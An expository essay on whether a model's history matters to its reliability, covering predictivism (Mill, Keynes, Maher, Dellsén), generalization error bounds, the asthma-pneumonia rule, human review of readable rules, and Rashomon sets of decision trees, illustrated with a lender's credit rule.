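Whether a rule will work is a separate question from why the lender chose it. People who take the middle position think the rule's history still helps answer the first question, but only as evidence about something the auditor can't observe, such as whether the rule got its good score by luck.

Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century about a simpler version of this problem, which is whether data support a hypothesis more strongly if it predicted them than if someone built it to fit them. Predictivism is the view that they do.

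### Mill and Keynes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an early dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance and must be true. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientists gave them much weight.

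In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis gains no support from being proposed before the data are seen. Prediction can seem to matter because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it. That reason and the data together make the hypothesis credible, whichever came first. A mere guess gains nothing from being made early. Suppose the bank's analysts proposed the two-year rule because people often move after losing a job, and the loan records then fit it. On Keynes's account, the rule would have had just as much support if the analysts had looked at the records before thinking of the reason.

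Keynes is right that evidence doesn't support a hypothesis any better just because the hypothesis came first. But an auditor may not know whether the analysts had good reasons for proposing it, and a successful prediction can be evidence that they did.

### Twenty coin flips

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) makes this point with a thought experiment about coin flips. Maher used 99 flips, but 20 are enough. A forecaster writes down predictions for 21 flips before anyone tosses the coin. A copyist watches the first 20 flips, writes them down and adds a guess about the next one. The two lists are identical, and both match all 20 flips so far.

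Maher assumes that a person's method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Suppose that, before the experiment, the probability that either person has a reliable method is 0.001. A reliable method would certainly get 20 flips right, while guessing would do so about once in a million attempts (2⁻²⁰). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the forecaster has a reliable method is now

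0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 2⁻²⁰) ≈ 0.999.

The forecaster's next call will be right if the method is reliable and has an even chance of being right if it isn't, so its overall probability of being right is about 0.9995.

Anyone can copy down 20 results, so the copyist's list is no evidence of a reliable method. The probability that the copyist has one stays at 0.001, and the copyist's next call is right with probability 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. An auditor who had only the two lists would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

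Maher concludes that how someone discovers a hypothesis can affect how well the evidence supports it, because a reason to think a method is reliable is also a reason to believe the hypotheses it produces.

The size of the effect depends on the starting probability that the method is reliable. If that had been one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the forecaster's next call would have only about a 0.76 probability of being right. If it had been zero, the 20 successes would give no reason to trust the next call. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, gives an example in which so many computers print different sequences that one is certain to match the coin. Nobody thinks any of the computers can predict coins, so the match is luck and that computer's next prediction is still a guess. Maher also accepts that the history is irrelevant when people already know how reliable the method is.

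Maher's real example is the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged 62 known elements in a pattern and predicted three more from the gaps. After chemists found two of them, gallium and scandium, they became much more confident that the third existed. Maher argues that adding two elements to 62 can't explain such a large change, so the chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted them. Historians disagree about this. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, consider it unclear how much the predictions persuaded chemists and how much the table's fit with known facts did.

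### What a successful prediction is evidence of

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The copyist's next call then seems about as trustworthy as the forecaster's, although only the forecaster predicted the earlier flips. Lange concludes that what matters is whether the list is an arbitrary conjunction, meaning a set of claims in which support for one gives no support to the others. A random-looking list seems arbitrary until someone predicts it, which suggests that an unnoticed pattern connects the flips. In the alternating list, anyone can see the pattern without a prediction.

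This objection applies well to readable models. If a reader can see what unites the parts of a rule, as in the alternating list, knowing the rule's history may add little. A successful prediction would be more informative if the rule were a collection of unrelated exceptions.

John Worrall also denies that time order matters. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, he argues that Maher's account is best read as a less well-formulated version of his own, in which it matters whether someone needed the data to fill a gap in the theory. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the pattern of light and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the claim that light is a wave of that length only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, if the bank tried every possible cut-off and two years fitted its records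 best, this is a reason to prefer two years to three, provided that length of residence matters at all.

Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. If the theorist designed a theory to fit the data, the design explains the fit, so the fit is no evidence of good aim. A fit that was not designed suggests that the theorist's method of choosing theories was aimed reliably at the truth. White thinks this evidence would be useful even to someone who knew everything the scientific community knew, because nobody fully understands how reliable their own instruments and standards of evidence are.

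White's argument is especially relevant to rules proposed by a neural network. Nobody can inspect the network's aim directly, so a record of correct predictions may be the best available evidence of it. But that record is evidence about the network's method, and the auditor needs it only if there is no good test of the rule itself.

### When it is safe to fit the data

Some philosophers have gone further than Maher and claimed that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Howson refutes this with an urn of black and white balls. Someone takes out all the balls, counts them, and states the proportion that are white. They built this hypothesis entirely from the data, and the data prove it.

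Deborah Mayo explains why cases like this are harmless. She calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it. Suppose a teacher calculates a class's average exam score from the students' marks. The teacher's average would have fitted the marks whatever they were. The claim about the average has still passed a severe test, because a false claim would not have fitted the marks.

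Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many aspects of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. The researchers found several strong correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. A false hypothesis could easily pass this test, because the researchers would have reported whichever correlations happened to be strong.

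Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it doesn't guard against overfitting, or fitting accidents in the data at the cost of accuracy on new cases. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds a theory from the first part and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds a theory from all of it. To someone who knows nothing else, Penny's success is evidence that her theory isn't overfitted.

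Someone who has both theories may be able to check for overfitting directly. One method is the Akaike Information Criterion, which scores a type of model by how well its best version fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity:

log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters.

An extra parameter is therefore worth adding only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than one. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once people can compare the scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. Douglas and Magnus reply that the formula depends on assumptions that may not hold, so successful prediction is still a useful check.

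An auditor can count the parameters in a readable model, but that count doesn't show how many other models the search tried. A program that tried a million equations with two parameters each had many more chances to fit a coincidence in the data than an auditor would infer from the two parameters in the equation it chose.

### Data that nobody had a reason to fake

Prediction also has a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that scientists who have already announced a hypothesis have a motive to invent or distort data to confirm it. If they collected the data before anyone had thought of the hypothesis, they can't have distorted the data to fit it.

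Dellsén's examples include Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow peas for every green one in the second generation, and he reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. The statistician R. A. Fisher thought Mendel's results were too close to the predictions and that someone, perhaps an assistant, had falsified most of them. Dellsén also cites an analysis of surveys in which 2 per cent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data.

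Doubts about the data reduce the support for the hypothesis. Suppose an auditor gives the two-year rule a 0.8 probability of being sound if the repayment records are accurate, and 0.3 if they aren't. If the auditor is 99 per cent sure of the records, the rule's probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.80. If the auditor is only 90 per cent sure, it falls to 0.75. The auditor might reasonably be surer of old records than of a trial the bank ran after it announced the rule.

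Prediction and accommodation often have different advantages in the same case, and Dellsén sees no general way to tell which advantage is greater. But the advantage of accommodation nearly disappears if the auditor collects the data, since the auditor knows whether it was faked. So a trial run by the auditor is better than either the bank's old records or the bank's own trial.

It also deals with a form of cheating that Douglas and Magnus describe, in which a scientist secretly runs an experiment, adjusts a theory to fit the result, then publicly predicts that result and repeats the experiment to get it again. A bank could do the same by "predicting" the repayments in records it had already searched.

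### Luck in a large search

The number of candidates in a search affects how impressive the winner's score is. Suppose a program has 1,000 rules that answer yes or no at random, and scores them on ten past cases. The probability that any one rule gets all ten right is 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

1 − (1,023 ÷ 1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62.

The program is therefore more likely than not to find a rule with a perfect score, even though that rule will get only about half of new cases right. A single random rule picked in advance would have had only about a 0.001 chance of a perfect score.

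With 20 cases instead of ten, the probability that any of the 1,000 rules is perfect falls to about 0.001. An auditor therefore needs to weigh the number of rules against the number of cases, and statisticians have methods for this.

### Three limits on the error

Suppose a rule makes mistakes on 12 per cent of the cases in a sample. Its true error rate is its error rate across the whole population the sample came from. The auditor wants a limit on the gap between the two rates. The limits below are for 1,000 independent cases and 95 per cent confidence. In the formulas, *n* is the number of cases and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails, here 0.05.

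The simplest limit is for one rule tested on fresh data. A result called Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n) ≈ 0.043.

The true error rate of the rule that got 12 per cent wrong should therefore lie between about 8 and 16 per cent. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that people who use machine learning normally check a chosen rule on an independent test set, which lets them use a limit of this kind.

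The next limit applies when a program scores a million rules on the same 1,000 cases and keeps the best, provided the list of rules was fixed before anyone saw the cases. Any of the million scores could be misleading, so each rule is allowed only a millionth of the 5 per cent chance of a misleading score. The total chance that any score is misleading is then at most 5 per cent, even if no two are ever misleading together. Replacing δ with δ ÷ 1,000,000 in the formula gives a limit of about 0.094, only a little more than twice the limit for one rule, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of rules.

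The difference can still decide whether a result is good evidence. In the earlier example, the residence rule picked out 400 past borrowers, 70 of whom defaulted, a rate of 17.5 per cent compared with the usual 10 per cent. If the bank had tested only this rule, on 400 fresh cases with the same result, the limit would be about 0.068. The group's true default rate would then be at least 10.7 per cent, which is good evidence against these borrowers. If the rule was the best of a million on those records, the limit is about 0.148 and the true rate could be as low as 2.7 per cent, so the 70 defaults are almost no evidence against them.

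An auditor may not know how many rules the program tried. The last limit avoids this problem by counting all the rules that someone could have written. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so there are 2ᴸ different strings of L bits, and at most 2ᴸ rules that someone can write in exactly L bits. If they share the permitted chance of failure equally, the limit for each is

ε = √((L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2n).

For L = 40 there are about a trillion possible rules, and the limit is about 0.125.

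The same formula works for a language whose rules vary in length if a rule with a code of L bits gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ, so that shorter rules get more. No rule's code may be the beginning of another's, which ensures that the shares add up to at most one, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses such shares to divide up the chance of failure in its own limit for language models.

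One way to meet the condition is to write each rule's length in front of the rule. The code for lengths in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) adds ten bits to a 40-bit rule and raises its limit from 0.125 to about 0.138.

### Why the search no longer matters

The last limit holds whether a manager guessed the rule, a program found it after a billion attempts, or a neural network proposed it after memorising all 1,000 cases. This is because there is a probability of at least 95 per cent that every rule in the language, including the one the bank chose, has a true error rate within its own limit of its measured one.

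This gives an auditor some assurance from only a rule's shortness and its score. Suppose every rule in a simple language names one of 64 fields on the application form, one of 128 cut-offs, and whether to refuse people above or below the cut-off. Each rule then takes 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 bits, so the limit for the two-year rule on 1,000 cases would be about 0.082. For a decision tree that takes 1,000 bits to write, the limit would be about 0.59, which is useless because even a coin flip is wrong only half the time.

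This doesn't mean that short rules are more likely to be true. Sterkenburg (2023), in an earlier paper also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that simplicity plays only an incidental part in such results. These results depend on the number of possible rules, and there can be only a few short ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same point about a small set of very complex hypotheses. The best of a million long rules fixed in advance would have the same limit of 0.094 as the best of a million short ones.

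The auditor also has to make sure that nobody designed the language after seeing the data. Otherwise, the bank could invent a language in which its favourite rule takes one bit. An auditor can prevent this without the bank's help by measuring the rule in a language that existed before the records did. If the bank used the same records to construct a "stability score" and then based its rule on that score, the auditor also has to count the score's definition towards the rule's length.

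The data are a harder problem, because the limit assumes they are a random sample. A bank that drew 20 samples and showed the auditor only the most flattering one would have had 20 chances to get a misleading result. An auditor relying on the limit can therefore ignore how the bank found the rule, but not how it chose the records. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, Peter Achinstein thinks that the way people select evidence helps to explain why predictivism seems plausible.

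The people the bank will use the rule on must also resemble those in the records. A large random sample of past patients would have given a tight limit for the asthma and pneumonia rule, but the rule would still have been dangerous once doctors stopped giving asthma patients extra treatment. Sterkenburg warns that such changes can make a rule unreliable even if the sampling assumption was reasonable when people chose the rule.

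The 95 per cent is the probability, before anyone draws the sample, that the sample will be a good guide. Once the auditor has seen the score, it isn't strictly the probability that this rule's true error is within the limit. Sterkenburg mentions one way to bridge the gap, by reasoning that either the limit holds or something exceptional has happened, and then ruling out the exceptional. An auditor who checks many banks this way should expect to be wrong now and then.

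An auditor can't use any of these limits to find out why the bank chose its rule. If a rule about time in a job also takes 14 bits and makes the same number of mistakes on the same records, it has the same limit of 0.082 as the residence rule.

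## Rule learning: can a reader tell that a rule is spurious?

The limits on a rule's error hold only if future cases resemble the ones in the records. A reader who knows the subject may notice when future cases will differ. The usual example is the rule that asthma makes pneumonia less deadly, which looked wrong to the people who read it. How well this example shows that reading a rule is a safeguard depends on how much the readers learned from the rule and how much they already knew.

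### How a rule learner builds its list

The rule came from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of these patients died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how two programs learned rules from these records.

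The first program, RL, generated candidate rules by starting with general rules and making them more specific. It kept each rule that was right often enough and covered at least one patient whom no earlier rule covered. One rule predicted a low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes a version in which RL produced 738 rules.

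The other program, OP, chose among them. It took the strongest rule, re-rated the rest with extra weight on the patients that the first rule got wrong, added the best remaining rule, and repeated the process. It then compared the first rule alone, the first two, the first three and so on, and kept the set whose errors on the training cases were least serious overall.

The researchers chose how much weight to give each kind of error. When they weighted both kinds equally, the program classified 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 422 of those died. When they gave a missed death 30 times the weight of a false alarm, it classified 1,521 patients as low-risk, and 15 of those died. Overall accuracy fell from 90 to 45 per cent, but the less accurate rules suited the clinicians better because they wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent in the low-risk group. The finished rules don't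 include the weighting that determined which rules were kept.

In the 1997 study, the finished sets had between 90 and 427 rules. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths on each side and chose the larger total. Each rule is easy to read, but hardly anyone could work out the combined effect of 427 of them. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with newer rule learners, where several rules about the same features can apply at once and support opposite predictions. A doctor could therefore find an asthma rule in such a set without knowing whether it changed the prediction for a particular patient.

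### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner found the rule in one of the project's datasets. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, and this extra treatment produced the pattern.

The researchers had little reason to prefer one model to another based on accuracy on the large dataset. The 1997 study compared eight models, including logistic regression, a neural network and the rule learner. When each model selected the 10 to 60 per cent of patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, the error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

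Caruana and colleagues mention a much wider gap on another dataset, where a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who did badly than to a random patient who did well. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the full results for that dataset of 2,287 patients. A set of 35 rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's 0.863. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 cases but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, possibly because of how it selected its variables. The gap between the network and logistic regression is therefore weak evidence that readable models in general were less accurate.

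The team still regarded the neural networks as the most accurate models, but decided not to try them on patients. It could have dealt with the asthma problem, for example by retraining the networks without asthma patients, but it was more worried about patterns nobody had found. If hospitals also gave pregnant women extra care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but its weight for asthma was visible, and a person could set it to zero or make it positive.

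The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma as a variable but don't mention the rule, so the story depends on the later account by Caruana, a co-author of the 1997 paper.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a contribution from each variable and a few pairs of variables, and a person can view each contribution as a graph. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk on this work, the model is as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

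The new model had also learned the asthma pattern. It predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that extra care explains these two patterns as well. The 1990s team had not recognised either pattern, although it had readable models of the same patients. Those models may not have contained the two patterns, but if they did, the reviewers missed two dangerous patterns while catching one.

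### What the rule left out

Anyone who read the rule could see the pattern, and a doctor could see that it contradicted medical knowledge. But the rule didn't mention intensive care, and none of the 46 variables recorded how a hospital treated a patient, so a reader could not have found the cause in the rule or even in the whole dataset. The explanation had to come from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

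Caruana and colleagues state the explanation as fact and don't report a test of it, but other explanations are also plausible. They suggest that people with chronic lung disease may also get care earlier, and the same could be true of people with asthma. The rule would be the same whether asthma patients did well because they reached hospital with a milder infection or because intensive care saved them, but sending them home would be less dangerous in the first case.

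The rule is also little help in repairing the model. A doctor can make the weight for asthma positive, but the records include nobody who was treated at home, so they can't show how large the weight should be.

Knowing how the researchers had collected the data would have helped. The 1997 study states its main assumption, that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A reader who knew this had reason to suspect any variable that affects how hospitals treat patients. Many variables do, but reading the model showed that asthma was a problem.

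Reading a model can occasionally uncover a fact about the data. In the 2015 model, the graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers investigated and found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range, apparently because the database stored normal rates as zero.

More often, the reader sees a pattern and has to guess the reason. The same model shows small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86, and a fall after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may come from retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. They think the jump at 86 could mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or could be an error in the model. They attribute the fall after 100 to overfitting, but add that people who live that long may have unusually good genes. These explanations are sensible, but a reader can't tell from the graph which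 are right. To check the jump at 86, they propose training the model on another sample to see whether the jump reappears.

### Would a neural network have hidden the pattern?

Defenders of readable models can reply that the doctors at least had a rule to object to, whereas they couldn't have seen the pattern in a neural network. In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model that was trained on a million patients and scored 0.95 on test data, and argued that it would still be unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The asthma case supports this, because the test patients had received the same extra care, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. The team's only reason for concluding that its networks had learned the pattern was that the rule learner had.

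"Altogether" is too strong, though, because anyone who can run a network can enter the same patient twice, with and without asthma, and compare the two predictions. Checking all 46 variables this way takes 46 comparisons for each patient, plus 1,035 to cover every pair. A computer can do that easily, but somebody still has to look through the results and notice that the one for asthma is odd. The readable model makes this much easier, because the pattern is already written down.

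### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom.

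The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-variable model without its weights. The model greatly overpriced the final apartment, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

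In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made a difference. The difference returned in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, but essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the odd apartment. The effect of the warning fits this explanation.

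The participants were laypeople correcting one price at a time, so the results don't directly show how well a doctor would judge a list of rules. The researchers' own experience is also evidence that reading a model can reveal its faults. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, realised the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, and used this to design the test. But they were looking for a fault, while the participants were trying to estimate a price, so a hospital shouldn't count on doctors to notice a model's faults while they are using it.

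Even experts who are asked to look for faults in a model can struggle. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a study in which data scientists looked for common problems in a model, using the kind of graphs that revealed the asthma pattern and another tool. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs showed.

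More recent studies raise similar doubts. In *AtomEx* (2026), participants studied a scorecard that was meant to describe how an image classifier worked. It was a short list of visual features with points for each. Participants then predicted the classifier's yes-or-no answers for new photos and were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. On photos where the scorecard gave the wrong prediction, they were right only 30 per cent of the time, because they followed the scorecard.

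*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-based Explanations through Information Retrieval* (2025) found that people rated a medical model's simplified output as easier to interpret than its raw rules. But people can find a rule clear without noticing that it is wrong. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students in computer science marked which features used by an image classifier were spurious, which is closer to an auditor's task. The study had only six sessions, too few to estimate reliably how often reviewers miss a fault.

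### Review as a diagnostic test

An auditor can treat reading a rule like a medical test, which is useful only if sick and healthy people tend to get different results. To judge how useful reading is, the auditor needs to know how often sound rules pass review and how often spurious ones do. None of these studies measures both rates for people judging rules, so the numbers below are only illustrations.

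Suppose 200 of 1,000 rules are spurious, and reviewers pass 95 per cent of the sound rules and 30 per cent of the spurious ones. Then 760 sound rules and 60 spurious ones pass. The chance that a rule is spurious is 20 per cent before the review and about 7 per cent (60 in 820) once it has passed.

This assumes that most spurious rules look wrong, as the asthma rule did, but many may not. If the hospital's records had exaggerated the danger of a condition that doctors already considered dangerous, a reviewer would have had no reason to object to the resulting rule. The table shows how the value of a pass changes when spurious rules look more plausible.

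| Share of spurious rules that pass | Sound rules passed | Spurious rules passed | Chance that a passed rule is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 760 | 60 | 7 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 760 | 180 | 19 per cent |
| All, because every rule was selected for passing | 800 | 200 | 20 per cent |

When 90 per cent of the spurious rules pass, the review hardly changes the auditor's estimate. Rejections also become less reliable. The reviewers would reject 40 sound rules and only 20 spurious ones, so a rejected rule would probably be sound. Reviewers could realistically reject sound rules because unusual behaviour by a medical model can be clinically valid, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out.

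In the last row, the search used advance knowledge of which rules the reviewers would accept, and kept only those. Every rule therefore passes review, so passing is no evidence that a rule isn't spurious.

A developer doesn't need to deceive anyone for this to happen. Suppose a team shows a reviewer one spurious rule after another until one is accepted, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing. The chance that one passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. An auditor who is told only that the final rule passed would greatly overestimate how strict the review had been.

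A program can also select rules for their effect on readers. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model and looks for classifiers with interesting rules, even if the classifiers are only slightly more accurate than chance. The paper discloses this aim, and interesting rules are not necessarily plausible, but a lender could use a similar method to find rules that sound reasonable to a regulator.

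How much the review tells us therefore depends on where the two-year rule came from. If the rule was selected from a million candidates without regard to how they sound, passing the review is some evidence for it, because many rules that fit the data by luck would have looked absurd. Passing is weaker evidence if a language model proposed the rule, because the rule was then likely to sound reasonable whether or not it was true. It is almost no evidence if a manager chose the rule for how it would look in a letter.

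Using an AI system as the reviewer doesn't avoid the problem. A search program could submit thousands of rules to the reviewer, or to a copy of it, and keep the ones that pass. Before giving any weight to a pass, an auditor should find out how many rules the program tried and whether it had access to the reviewer.

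## Decision trees: why this one among many equally good ones?

Reviewers usually see only the rule that a search returned. Other rules may have fitted the records just as well and would have passed the same review. For small decision trees, researchers can now list many of these alternatives, so an auditor can find out how much choice the builder had.

### How a greedy learner grows a tree

Most software builds decision trees greedily. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) explains that the early programs CART and C4.5 start at the top and add one question at a time, without going back to improve earlier ones. At each step, the program tries every available question, such as whether income is below $30,000, and keeps the one that best separates defaulters from everyone else. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups that question creates.

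A tiny change in the records can change the first question in a decision tree. Suppose a learner has 1,000 past loans and, to keep the arithmetic simple, picks the question that leads to the fewest mistakes. A question about income misclassifies 240 borrowers and one about missed payments misclassifies 241, so income goes at the top. If two borrowers whom only the income question classified correctly are deleted, income still makes 240 mistakes but missed payments makes 239, so missed payments goes at the top instead. Every later question may change too, because the learner now chooses it using a different group of borrowers. Someone comparing the two trees might think the lender had changed its view of why people default, even though the only change in the data was the loss of two records.

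Greedy learners can also miss good trees. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict default, so a greedy learner gains nothing by splitting on either one first, although together they predict every default. In *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) note that greedy trees can be arbitrarily larger than the best ones.

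### What "optimal" explains

Newer programs look for the best sparse tree, meaning one with few endings, or leaves. They usually minimise this score:

share of records the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty that someone chooses.

The search is hard because there are so many trees. A tree is either a single leaf or a question with a smaller tree on each side, and the smaller trees have no use for a question already asked. The number of trees with *p* yes-or-no features and at most *d* levels of questions is therefore

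T(*p*, *d*) = 1 + *p* × T(*p* − 1, *d* − 1)², with T(*p*, 0) = 1.

For 20 features and four levels, the successive counts are 18, then 5,833, then about 646 million, and finally about 8.4 × 10¹⁸.

A program can avoid checking every tree by ruling out whole families at once. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The program takes a half-built tree and assumes that the unfinished parts will make no mistakes. Suppose the best (lowest) score so far is 0.25. If the finished parts of another tree already get 22 per cent of the records wrong, and it has four leaves at 0.01 each, its score can't fall below 0.26, so the program can discard every tree that begins this way. When the program finishes, it has proved that no allowed tree scores better than the winner.

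This gives an auditor a reason for the choice, which anyone with the same data and settings can check by running the search again. But the reason depends on the settings. With 1,000 records and λ = 0.01, a tree with four leaves and 240 mistakes scores 0.280 and beats a tree with six leaves and 225 mistakes, which scores 0.285. With λ = 0.005, the scores are 0.260 and 0.255, so the larger tree wins. A manager who preferred one of these trees could choose the penalty that made it optimal, and nobody could detect this by reading the tree.

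The allowed questions also affect which trees a program finds. Many programs consider only a few cut-offs for a number such as income. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) found in *ArborEnum* that this restriction can miss many good trees and some important features.

Calling a tree optimal also leaves out how narrowly it won. The runner-up may have made one more mistake in 1,000.

### Counting the near-optimal trees

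The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that presents four different views of the same murder. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. If *t*\* is the best tree and Obj is the score defined above, Xin and colleagues' definition amounts to

R(ε) = {all allowed trees *t* with Obj(*t*) ≤ (1 + ε) × Obj(*t*\*)}.

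If the best score is 0.280 and ε is 0.05, the set includes every tree that scores 0.294 or less. With 1,000 records, a tree with the same number of leaves as the best one could make 14 more mistakes and still be in the set.

Xin and colleagues wrote the first program to list the whole set for sparse trees on real data. On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, it found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. On the COMPAS data about rearrest, with a penalty of 0.005 and a margin of 15 per cent, the set had about a trillion trees. On Monk2, a method that samples trees at random found only 488 different trees in the same time, and retraining ordinary learners on many subsets of the data produced around 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods scored too badly to belong to the set. An auditor who reran a learner a few hundred times would therefore greatly underestimate how many trees there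 were to choose from.

More recent programs handle larger problems. On a dataset of 5,000 customers and another about electricity, PRAXIS, a program by Heile and colleagues, found more than a million trees better than the best one from an earlier approximate method. ArborEnum goes further by considering every possible cut-off. On a credit dataset with 174,581 possible cut-offs, an exact search exceeded the limit of 100 hours or 128 gigabytes of memory, while the fastest approximation took just over a minute.

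These counts exaggerate how many different decision rules there are. A tree that splits on income and then, on both sides, on residence sorts people into the same four groups as a tree that splits in the reverse order, but they count as two trees. A margin of 15 per cent is also wide. If the best score were 0.30, the set would include trees that made 45 more mistakes per 1,000. The size of a Rashomon set is hard to interpret without knowing the margin and the penalty.

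The set also helps to explain why the winning tree is unstable. Xin and colleagues prove that after a share *k* of the records is deleted, the best tree for the remaining records is one that was already within a margin of 2*k* ÷ Obj(*t*\*) on the full data. If the best score is 0.28 and 1 per cent of the records are deleted, that margin is about 7 per cent. Losing a few records can therefore change which tree wins, but only to one that was already nearly as good. When they removed 1 per cent of the people from a survey about restaurant coupons, trees that had scored well usually still did, although the best tree could change.

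*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) attributes this abundance partly to noise in the outcomes. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on later events that no application form records, so no model can be much more accurate than the others. On a set of credit records from FICO, seven kinds of model, including a neural network, had average test accuracies between 70 and 74 per cent. A tree with only seven leaves got about 72 per cent. This is good evidence that a lender needn't give up much accuracy to have a readable model.

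But the FICO models relied on different information. When the researchers shuffled the figures for how much of each person's revolving credit was in use, the error measure rose by 23 per cent for logistic regression and did not change for the most accurate model.

### Income or postcode?

Two rules of the same length with the same score have the same statistical limit on their error, as long as future cases resemble the records. If future cases differ from the records, trees with the same score can perform very differently.

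Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers. The 400 with incomes below $30,000 all live in the northern postcode, and the other 600 live in the southern one. One decision tree refuses people with incomes below $30,000, and another refuses people in the northern postcode. The two trees agree about every past borrower, so they are equally accurate on these records.

Then a new railway line opens and people move between the districts. The risk still depends on income, with 60 per cent of low earners and 10 per cent of higher earners defaulting. The table shows how many people each tree classifies correctly, meaning that it refuses those who would default and accepts those who would repay.

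| Group | People | Would default | Income tree correct | Postcode tree correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past: low income, north | 400 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Past: higher income, south | 600 | 60 | 540 | 540 |
| New: low income, north | 200 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
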